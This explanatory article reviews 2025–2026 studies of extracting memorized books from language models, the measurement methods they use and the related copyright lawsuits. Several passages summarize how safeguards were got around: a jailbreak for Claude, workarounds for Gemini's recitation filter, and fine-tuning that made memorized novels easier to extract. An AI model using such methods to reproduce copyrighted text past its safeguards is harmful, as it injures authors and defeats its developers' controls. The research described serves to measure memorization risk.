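The chatbots are more likely to have used search in the informal trials on the chat pages, where companies often make it available by default, but the reported results don't include those trials. A sentence confirming that search was off in the main runs would have settled the question.

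### What the researchers claim about the training data

Extracting a passage shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the rest of the book was. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the training data included the text they extracted. For example, Claude returned 16,501 words of *A Game of Thrones*, and the claim covers only those words, not the other 276,000.

The Stanford–Yale team makes an exception for the four books that Claude returned almost whole. Strictly speaking, the extraction provides no evidence about the few thousand words missing from each. But it is hard to imagine a training set that contained nearly all of *1984* in order and lacked only the sentences Claude happened to get wrong.

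### Why each result is a lower bound

The argument does not work in reverse. If a model fails to produce a passage, it may still have memorized it, and even if it has not, the passage may still have been in its training data. For any book, the amounts should be in this order:

$$\text{counted} \le \text{copied in the output} \le \text{memorized} \le \text{in the training data}$$

The scoring rules miss some copied text. Refusals, limits on requests and early mistakes keep some memorized text out of the output, as the chapter-by-chapter runs on GPT-4.1 showed. Models also train on much more than they memorize. Llama 3.1 70B trained on *Sandman Slim*, but Cooper and colleagues recovered none of its text when they tried the method they had used to regenerate Harry Potter.

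A model can memorize far more text than anyone can extract from it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author that the model had never seen. Once quotations were removed, the model gave passages covering 68.5% of the older novel higher probabilities than anything in the newer one, which is evidence that it had memorized them. Yet someone could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Claude returned 0.8% of the same novel in a single run, which is a poor measure of how much of it Claude had memorized.

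## Disclosure, company replies and the copyright dispute

Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on September 9, 2025, and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. They followed a computer security practice in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the company a set time to fix it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. The researchers mention no reply from xAI.

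When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The researchers don't say which ones, or whether the others had better safeguards by then or were no longer available. They posted the paper four weeks later, on January 6, 2026.

Ninety days is often enough to fix a software bug, but memorized text is harder to remove. A company can train a new model on fewer copies of the same books, which is slow and expensive. It can also keep the existing model and add stricter refusals and filters, but the text remains in the weights, and anyone who gets around those safeguards can still extract it.

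The team published full side-by-side comparisons for only two of the 45 runs, Claude's on *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, because those books are in the public domain. For the copyrighted books, it printed short excerpts. Readers can't check the scoring of the other 43 runs against the complete text.

### Repeating the runs

By November 29, 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude's chat page. Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that their disclosure was the reason, and companies regularly replace old models. The removal matters to anyone who wants to check the results, because Claude produced all four of the nearly complete copies.

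Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 70B can regenerate *Harry Potter* with Cooper and colleagues' method and should get the same text. The weights of the four commercial models are not public, so outsiders can test them only while the companies offer them, and only with the safeguards in place at the time.

The researchers used dated versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, whose weights normally stay fixed. They called Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 by undated names, so someone using the same names later might get different models. Filters can also change while the weights stay the same. Failing to repeat a run would therefore be weak evidence against the original result, and succeeding with a newer model would be a finding about that model.

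### The Atlantic and Anthropic

In an article on January 9, 2026, The Atlantic treated the study as proof that the models contain copies of books. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was less sure about the word "contains". He told the magazine that a model might instead hold instructions for producing a copy "on the fly".

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law scholar Matthew Sag responds to The Atlantic's reading of the study. He discusses that reading alongside an argument from the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where a lawyer for the authors suing Anthropic compared training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its detail. On that view, a model only repeats its training data.

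The extraction results don't fit that comparison well. A compressed recording approximately reproduces every song on the disc, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized very little of most books, and Claude returned hardly any of *Beloved*. It is reasonable to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet held a copy of *1984* in some form, but not that the whole model was a compressed library.

Anthropic told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the technique was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book. This is true for Claude, where the *Harry Potter* run needed a jailbreak and cost about $120. Ahmed and colleagues concede the point, quoting a remark from the Llama study that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

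The reply is less convincing for the other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books without a jailbreak, and the Gemini run that returned about three-quarters of *Harry Potter* cost $2.44. That run was still not ordinary use, because the researchers had tuned the settings and worked around Google's safeguard against recitation. The output was also a poor substitute for buying the novel, since about a quarter of the text was missing.

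Authors and publishers are arguing in court about whether the company has infringed copyright, which is a separate question from whether extraction is a convenient way to pirate a book.

### When an output infringes

Copyright gives the owner of a book the exclusive right to reproduce it, with exceptions. A chatbot reply that contains most of a chapter of *1984* looks like a reproduction, and it does not matter that a few words are wrong. In the United States, the company's main defense is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors:

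- the purpose of the use
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work was copied
- the effect on the market for it

A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it adds a new purpose or character. AI companies argue that training qualifies because they use books to teach a model general patterns of language, whereas authors write books for people to read. That argument is weaker for a memorized book. Lee and others wrote in an earlier legal analysis, which Ahmed and colleagues quote, that when a model memorizes a work and outputs it verbatim, "there is no transformation in content."

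Another dispute is over who makes the copy. In a German case, OpenAI argued that users produce a chatbot's output and are responsible for it, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. That argument is stronger when a user has sent thousands of scrambled instructions to defeat a safeguard than when the user has simply asked for the text. Ahmed and colleagues expect this difference to matter in court. They add that perfect safeguards may be impossible, so companies may only have to make reasonable efforts. By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models refused the opening request, would be in a stronger position than Google and xAI.

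Two federal rulings from California in June 2025 left most of this undecided. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges held that copying books to train a language model was fair use. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Ahmed and colleagues write that both judges found the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Neither judge therefore had to decide what would follow if a model returned a plaintiff's whole novel.

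The *Kadrey* plaintiffs may have lacked such evidence because of which books they had written. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Authors can't show extraction of a book the model has barely memorized, even if it returns much of another author's work.

Memorization is also an imperfect guide to infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the harms that copyright law recognizes and look for them in models' outputs. In the extraction study, Claude returned nearly all of *Frankenstein*, which infringed nothing because the novel is in the public domain. GPT-4.1 wrote new scenes with characters from *A Game of Thrones*. These scenes don't count as extraction, but copyright can cover more than exact wording. Ahmed and colleagues note that such text may interest lawyers and leave its analysis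 to others.

### How often ChatGPT users receive training text

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish deliberate extraction from regurgitation, in which a model outputs a copy regardless of what the user intended. The book study measured extraction. In lawsuits in New York, OpenAI and its opponents have been counting instances of regurgitation in records of real conversations.

Thirteen authors, among them George R.R. Martin and John Grisham, brought one of these suits together with the Authors Guild. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) does not dispute, for the purposes of the motion, that the company trained some of its models on one or more of the authors' books. It argues that ChatGPT almost never shows users any text from those books.

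OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations, containing 95 million outputs, for passages from 212 books. The last row of the table shows the result of a similar search for articles from news publishers, including the *New York Times*, that are suing OpenAI before the same judge. That figure comes from *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land.

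| Search | Conversations | Instances found | One instance per |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, books | 20 million | 14 | 1.4 million conversations |
| Authors' side, books | 108 million | 31 | 3.5 million conversations |
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 20 million | 24 | 830,000 conversations |

The passages were also short. Twelve of the 14 from OpenAI's search of books had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most would have been too short for the standard 50-token test, and only the longest could have met the 100-word minimum in the book study. According to the brief, no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book. That is hard to believe of the 122-word passage, because the book would need more than 700,000 words, well over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.

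The two sides roughly agree on the counts but disagree about what they mean. OpenAI relies on a 2015 ruling about Google Books. In that case, an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool because the short extracts it displayed did not replace the originals. A chatbot that gives one user in a million a sentence or two from a novel doesn't replace the novel either. These counts are better evidence than a laboratory extraction on the fourth fair-use factor, harm to the market.

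They are much weaker evidence about what the models have memorized. Nearly all the conversations in the sample presumably had nothing to do with these 212 books, so they would not be expected to produce text from them. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT supplies a book's text when someone asks for it. Rijo reports one result of roughly this kind for the news articles, where prompts covering 710 of them produced more than 68,000 outputs and no regurgitation.

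A tiny rate can also produce a fair number of cases. OpenAI says it has over a billion users. If each had one conversation, the rate in the first row would produce about 700 instances from these 212 books alone, though most would be no longer than a sentence or two.

The rate may be low only because a filter removed the copied text. OpenAI built a filter that checks replies against a list of training passages that the company's tests had found prone to regurgitation, because comparing them with the whole training set would be infeasible. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it had such a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

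Adding those 88 million logs to the original 20 million gives 108 million, the size of the sample the authors' side searched. If the sample came from these logs, most of the conversations took place before the filter existed, and the authors' side still found only 31 instances. This would suggest that the filter is not the main reason for the low rate, and that few people ask ChatGPT for long passages from these books with prompts that work.

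Deliberate extraction produces very different results. An expert for the authors sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which contained passages from the books and an instruction to continue them. The longest unbroken passage the models returned was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about seven printed pages. OpenAI points out in its brief that this is only 0.62% of the novel. But elsewhere in the brief, it describes regurgitation as a model supplying "the next few sentences" of a passage it has been trained on hundreds of times.

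The 1,899-word passage is also more than twice as long as the longest block that Ahmed and colleagues report from GPT-4.1. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4.1 is not among the models in the authors' case and the expert supplied far more of the books' text. OpenAI's figure is the length of the longest single passage and does not measure how much of the novel the expert recovered in total, as nv-recall would.

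In the news publishers' case, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts. By Rijo's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so if the 2.6% refers to all of them, the experts obtained parts of at most about 280,000. Rijo adds that the experts used models not open to the public and settings available only through the programming interface. Ahmed and colleagues used interfaces open to any paying developer.

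OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 instances in a filing of October 23, 2026, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' motion concerns only training, so OpenAI is using the rarity of copied outputs to defend copying that happened before there were any outputs. As of November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

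All these counts come from OpenAI's products. They are no guide to how often people using Claude, Gemini or Grok receive text from books.

### Whether the weights are a copy

Even with a filter that blocked every line of *1984*, a company could have a legal problem if its model's weights were themselves a copy of the novel. Copying the model to another server could then count as copying the novel, and releasing the weights could count as distributing it.

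The possible penalties are also more severe. As The Atlantic explains, plaintiffs could ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and a company might then have to retrain its model from scratch on licensed material. An infringing output would be much easier to remedy, because the company could block it and pay damages.

A German court has ruled that a model's weights can be a copy of a work. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and Munich Regional Court I decided largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains the reasoning. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT produced them in response to very simple questions, such as a request for the refrain of a named song, and the court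 considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

The judges concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was enough to count as reproduction under European law. OpenAI had argued that GEMA needed to identify the specific data inside the model that made up each lyric. The court disagreed and held OpenAI liable for the lyrics both in the model and in its replies.

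This reasoning resembles Ahmed and colleagues' argument from long matches. The Munich court had an easier case on the facts because OpenAI admitted to training on the lyrics, and GEMA obtained them with a single question, without a jailbreak or a program sending hundreds of requests.

The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Preiss and Hersey (2025), writing for the legal news service MLex, expected the appeal to focus on memorization. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The case could then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which already has a related case from Hungary. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges did not refer questions to that court because they thought the answers were clear.

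The appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, when the same regional court largely sided with GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reports that the case involved six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that this judgment is not yet final either.

In November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. But if a company offers one model in both countries, its weights could be ruled an infringing copy in one and not in the other.

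American courts have not decided the question. They have generally rejected the broader claim that training alone makes a model an unlawful adaptation of every work in its training data. That claim would cover *The Duchess War* as much as *Harry Potter*, while a claim based on memorization would cover only the works a model has memorized.

### A test based on ease of extraction

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper discuss whether a model contains copies of works under American law. Copyright law was written for objects such as books, films and disks, which either hold a work or don't. A model holds statistical relationships that might produce the work or something else, and neither the statute nor earlier cases settle whether that is a copy. They predict that American courts will look at what the model does in practice. Under this approach, a model contains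 a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs".

They call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they think it is the most likely outcome under current rules.

By this test, the answer would vary by book and by model. A judge could reasonably find that extracting *Harry Potter* was straightforward from Llama and Gemini but not from Claude, because only Claude required a jailbreak. Yet Claude had probably memorized at least as much of the novel as Gemini had.

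In the Claude example, much of the effort went into getting past safeguards, which a company can change without changing the weights. If a court counts that effort, a company could turn an infringing copy into a lawful one by training its model to refuse more firmly or by adding a filter. If the court ignores it, someone has to estimate how easily the text would come out of an unprotected model, and outsiders can't test that for a commercial product. The Stanford–Yale study measured models and safeguards together, so it supplies evidence for a test that counts the effort of getting past safeguards, but only a lower bound on how easily the text would come out without them.

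Both writers disclose ties to the industry. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and in a suit against Stability AI, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper worked full-time for Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in New York, during the extraction experiments and until December 2025. Lemley was also a researcher on the Llama study and commented on a draft of the later paper.

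These ties are a reason to read the legal argument with some care, since its test would clear a company of holding any text that is hard to extract. But the technical findings gave authors better evidence against Meta and Anthropic than the plaintiffs had in 2025.

American publishers have begun to make the claim about weights directly. Cognella's *Complaint* (2026), filed in May, alleges that Anthropic embedded near-verbatim copies of copyrighted works, including Cognella's own, in Claude's weights. Cognella publishes textbooks and course readers for universities, so the extraction study, whose books were nearly all famous novels, gives its allegation little support. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, Cognella would have to show that someone can readily extract its own textbooks from Claude.

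## What other tests of memorized books found in 2026

Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost nothing of *The Hunger Games*, *A Game of Thrones* or *The Da Vinci Code* from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their procedure could not show whether Gemini had memorized little of these novels or had memorized them but departed from the text while reproducing it. Other tests published in 2026 help answer this because they do not require a model to continue a book from its first line.

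### Training models to expand plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, including the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School, used fine-tuning. This is a service that lets customers train an existing model further on their own examples. The team's examples taught each model to turn a detailed plot summary into a full passage in a named author's style, as a writing assistant might. The team then gave the model summaries of passages from books that were not among the examples.

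The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they first trained the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

Liu and colleagues call their score "book memorization coverage." They split each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and collected 100 replies for each passage. A program searched each reply for runs of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. It cut out any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt and kept what was left if it was still at least five words long.

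$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book that at least one reply matched}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Before the extra training, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4%, and it never produced more than 26 consecutive words of a passage. Afterwards, the three models averaged 35% on books by authors they had trained on and 49% on the other 51 books, probably because those books include more bestsellers. The abstract reports coverage of up to 85 to 90%, and the highest single score is 91.9%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. GPT-4o also produced the longest unbroken run, 467 words of *The Hunger Games*.

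The replies for one book add up to about 100 times its length, and the matching words are scattered through a great deal of invented text. Coverage of 90% therefore does not mean that the model wrote out 90% of the book, as Claude did with *1984*, and a reader could not have used the replies as a substitute for the novel. The prompts contained summaries instead of passages, but the researchers needed the whole book both to write the summaries and to find the matches. Cooper estimates that the replies from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

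### How much of the coverage is memorized text

Cooper, who also worked on the Stanford–Yale study, published a critique of the coverage score in September 2026. Cooper argues that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, since the usual minimum is about 37, and that a summary can supply the words that the program later counts as memorized.

Cooper illustrates the second objection with an invented example. A summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the book happens to contain the same eight words. The summary supplied nearly all of these words, but never five in a row, so the program removes none and counts all eight.

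GPT-4o's coverage of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis* is 43%, but no reply shared more than 17 consecutive words with the passage it was supposed to expand. None of those replies would count as extraction by the usual standard.

Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A revised version does:

| Length of match | Share of covered words, same author | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami |
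|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

More than three-quarters of the covered words in the table are in matches of fewer than ten words, which suggests that the coverage comes largely from short, generic matches. Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, citing the 5.6% in the last row. But if only runs of 50 words or more counted, average coverage would fall from 49% to about 2.7% for the books tested after training on Murakami, and from 35% to about 0.6% for the others.

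Liu and colleagues tried to measure chance matches by comparing 30 of the books with replies that the models had written for unrelated books. They found average coverage of 11.1%. That is well below their main results, but it probably underestimates false matches, because the summaries in the main experiment supplied names and events from the book being scored, which a summary of another novel can't do. The team did not run the whole procedure, summaries included, on novels newer than the models, and Cooper objects to this omission.

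The lowest of the 243 scores is 19.6%, for GPT-4o on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*. In the 200-book version of the Llama study, Cooper and colleagues found coverage below 2% for most books. Liu and colleagues chose well-known authors, which explains part of the difference. But because none of their scores fell below 19%, the measure is not much use for identifying books that a model has barely memorized.

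Cooper does accept the long matches as real extraction. Matches of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's replies cover 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.9% of *Coraline*. No summary could have led a model to write that much of either book by accident.

Liu and colleagues also found that the models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one requested. Among matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from elsewhere in the book. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. These matches are good evidence against Cooper's second objection, at least for longer runs, because a summary of one scene is unlikely to supply the wording of another.

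### Training on synthetic stories

The researchers tested whether the extra training had only taught the models to write in a novelist's style, without bringing back anything they had memorized. They trained the same three models on machine-written stories and gave them summaries of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The table compares the results with those for models trained on Murakami. The figures for machine-written stories are from the paper, as quoted by Cooper.

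| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest run after Murakami | Longest run after synthetic stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 19.4% | 425 words | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 28.2% | 326 words | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.6% | 20.3% | 244 words | 90 words |

In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues describe the result for synthetic text as "near-zero extraction". This fairly describes GPT-4o's longest run, which was 18 words both before and after the extra training, but not the coverage scores. As Cooper points out, 19.4% cannot count as close to zero in this test if it counts as a fifth of a memorized book in the main one.

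Still, the difference between 18 words and 425 is too large to explain by style. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on synthetic stories, which were new to the models, had little such effect. The researchers think the models' original training almost certainly included Woolf and Murakami, so further training on those books made other memorized books easier to extract. This is plausible, but the comparison with synthetic text rests on one novel.

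A test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its series, supports the same explanation. Meta released versions of the model from before and after it was trained to act as an assistant. The earlier version reached coverage of 92.0% and produced up to 2,680 words in a row. The assistant version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, but rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after the researchers trained it on Murakami. Meta's assistant training had evidently made the books harder to extract but left much of their text in the weights, as Ma and colleagues' earlier experiment on Llama had suggested.

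### Books that the January study barely recovered

Three of the 81 books were also in the Stanford–Yale study, and both teams tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table's second column shows the near-verbatim recall that Ahmed and colleagues measured, and the other columns show Gemini's results after training on Murakami.

| Novel | Recall in the January study | Coverage after further training | Runs longer than 20 words | Minimum share of novel in those runs |
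|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.1% | 61.2% | 789 | 5.7% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 1.0% | 67.0% | 462 | 9.7% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0% | 47.7% | 121 | 1.8% |

The last column avoids most of the trouble with five-word matches because its runs don't overlap and each has at least 21 words. The 789 runs from *A Game of Thrones* therefore contain at least 16,569 of the novel's 292,416 words. Runs of 21 words are still shorter than the usual minimum, and some may include a phrase from the summary. But Gemini produced at least one run of 59 words or more from each novel.

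The extra training did not include these novels, so Gemini must have learned the passages earlier. Ahmed and colleagues' scores of 1% or less therefore understate what it had memorized, probably by a large factor for *A Game of Thrones* and *The Hunger Games*. They gave the model one attempt, in which it had to follow the book's text from the first page onward. Liu and colleagues started it afresh every few hundred words, with a description of what should happen next, and gave it 100 attempts each time.

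Google's filter probably lowered the new scores too. Gemini often returned an empty reply marked as recitation, with the title of the book it had matched, and the researchers saw such replies for all three novels. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books on its servers to check replies against. The filter must compare replies with something, but that could be a set of digital fingerprints rather than readable text.

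The new results leave some of the January findings unexplained. *Beloved* and *Catch-22* were not among the 81 books, and Liu and colleagues did not test Claude or Grok.

### Agreement between the three models

GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek had high and low coverage on largely the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the scores of each pair of models. They also tended to match the same words within a book. The researchers divided the number of words that two models both matched by the number that at least one matched. The result was 90 to 97% of the level a model reached when compared with itself.

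Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. That probably explains part of it, because Claude and Llama also tended to reproduce the same books in the earlier studies. But all three models received the same summaries, and their scores consist mostly of short matches. All three are likely to produce a phrase that is common or hinted at in a summary, whether or not they have memorized the book.

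The models differ much more in their long matches. On *Fifty Shades of Grey*, GPT-4o produced 716 runs longer than 20 words, Gemini 69 and DeepSeek 24, although their coverage scores were closer, at 79%, 53% and 56%. Google's filter blocked some replies for this book, which may explain Gemini's low count but not DeepSeek's. The main results do not include a figure for how well the models agree when only long runs are counted.

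The researchers also looked up the longest matches in two large collections of web text. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match there, which they present as evidence that companies trained on complete books. When they ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web in nearly the same words, so this search is weak evidence that the models learned them from pirated books.

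### Measuring probability instead of collecting replies

The Llama study measured the probability of exact passages, and some of its researchers have since extended the method to near-copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, an article for general readers, using a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy, the "careless people" who smash things up and then retreat. The researchers gave Llama 1 13B the 50 tokens before the target text and calculated the probability of several continuations.

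The exact text has a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. A version with an ellipsis in place of the final period is slightly more probable, at 0.148. A third version, with two small edits, has a probability of 0.067.

The standard 50-token test takes the most probable token at each step. Here that produces the version with the ellipsis, so the passage fails the test even though most readers would say the model has memorized it. Calculating the probability of the exact text shows the passage is extractable, but leaves out the near-copies. The three versions together have a probability of 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text alone.

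There are many more near-copies than these three. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the paper behind the article, counts any continuation that is no more than five edits from the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The quantity to estimate is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v\,:\,\text{edits}(v,\,\text{original}) \le 5} P(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

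This sum has too many terms to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two of the 50 tokens. The researchers could instead generate continuations at random and count the near-copies, but they would need about 100,000 samples per passage for a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold.

Their solution is a modified beam search. At each token, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. It ends with up to 800 complete continuations, discards those that differ from the original by more than five edits, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

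This works because the model has few plausible alternatives when it continues a memorized passage. A 50-token continuation can reach a probability of even 0.1% only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87. Nearly all of its tokens must therefore be at or near the top of the model's ranking, which is where the search looks. The search can still miss some near-copies, so the total probability it finds is a lower bound. For the *Gatsby* sentence, that total is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

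The researchers applied all four ways of counting to 10,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on. The table gives the share of passages that count as extractable under each.

| Method | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest measure finds about four times as many passages as the standard test. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text newer than the model, so chance matches alone do not explain the increase.

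For *The Great Gatsby*, the effect depends on model size. The method found 240 extractable passages in Llama 2 7B and 4,324 in Llama 2 70B, counting passages that overlap. A measure that requires exact text would have missed 1,606 (37%) of the passages in the larger model. Often the only difference was the spacing around a dash. One passage had a probability of 0.777 with an extra space after a dash, but fell below the threshold as written in the Books3 file.

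These results support Ahmed and colleagues' decision to merge blocks separated by small gaps.

### Text that is memorized but out of reach

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared older books with new ones by the same authors and found signs of memorization in Llama 3.1 70B far below the usual 0.1% threshold.

The researchers used the new books to set thresholds between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this measure, Llama had memorized 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. When the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold, those figures fell to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%, so most of the passages counted as memorized were far above the original thresholds. A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one of its passages passed the threshold.

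Most of this text is of no use to anyone who wants to read the book. The chance of getting a passage at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where *p* is its probability on each attempt. If *p* is $10^{-21}$, a 95% chance requires about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. Accepting up to five edits raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that they could expect to get within 100,000 attempts per passage from 12.3% to 18.7%.

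### What each measure can show

The percentages from these studies can't be compared directly, even for the same book. For *The Hunger Games*, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 32.6% from Claude in one run, and Liu and colleagues report coverage of 79% from GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 70B has coverage of 14% at the 0.1% threshold and 53% when the threshold is set by comparison with a newer novel. Some of the variation comes from the models, but the two Llama figures are for the same model and differ only in how probable a passage must be to count.

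| Measure | What a researcher needs | What it counts | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim recall (Ahmed and colleagues) | Paid access to a chatbot and the book's opening | Long, closely matching blocks in the book's order | Misses text after a refusal or an early mistake |
| Coverage after further training (Liu and colleagues) | Permission to train the model, and the whole book | Runs of five or more words in any of 100 replies per passage | Misses filtered text; includes common phrases and words suggested by summaries |
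| Standard 50-token test | A model that continues text directly, and the passage | Exact copies along the most probable path | Misses copies with one changed comma, or just below the first choice |
| Probability of exact text | The model's token probabilities and the passage | The chance of producing exactly those 50 tokens | Misses near-copies |
| Probability of near-copies | Token probabilities and a beam search | A minimum for the chance of any version within five edits | Misses versions that the search drops |
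| Comparison with an unseen book | Token probabilities and a similar newer book | Passages more probable than any in the newer book | Misses weakly memorized text; includes text nobody could obtain in practice |

The studies' overlapping results indicate that a model may have memorized much of a famous novel even if it returns almost none of it when someone asks for the book from the beginning. The results don't support the idea that models have memorized most books to a similar degree. Even the most sensitive measure in these studies found almost no trace of *Killer Instinct* in Llama. Liu and colleagues' high average coverage might suggest otherwise, but it depends on five-word matches.

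Only near-verbatim recall shows what an ordinary customer could get from a chatbot without already owning the book, but refusals and filters affect it more than they affect the other measures. Outsiders can't apply the probability measures to Claude, GPT or Gemini. Further training gets around some of a commercial model's safeguards, provided the company sells that training as a service.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the newest commercial model in both Ahmed and colleagues' study and Liu and colleagues', so neither study measures how much later models have memorized. Developers have published some figures of their own. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues cite two examples that use the standard 50-token test, Meta's report on Llama 3 and a 2024 report by Google's Gemini team. A model can have a low average on that test, like the one percent that Meta cited to the Copyright Office, and still have memorized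 a few books almost entirely.
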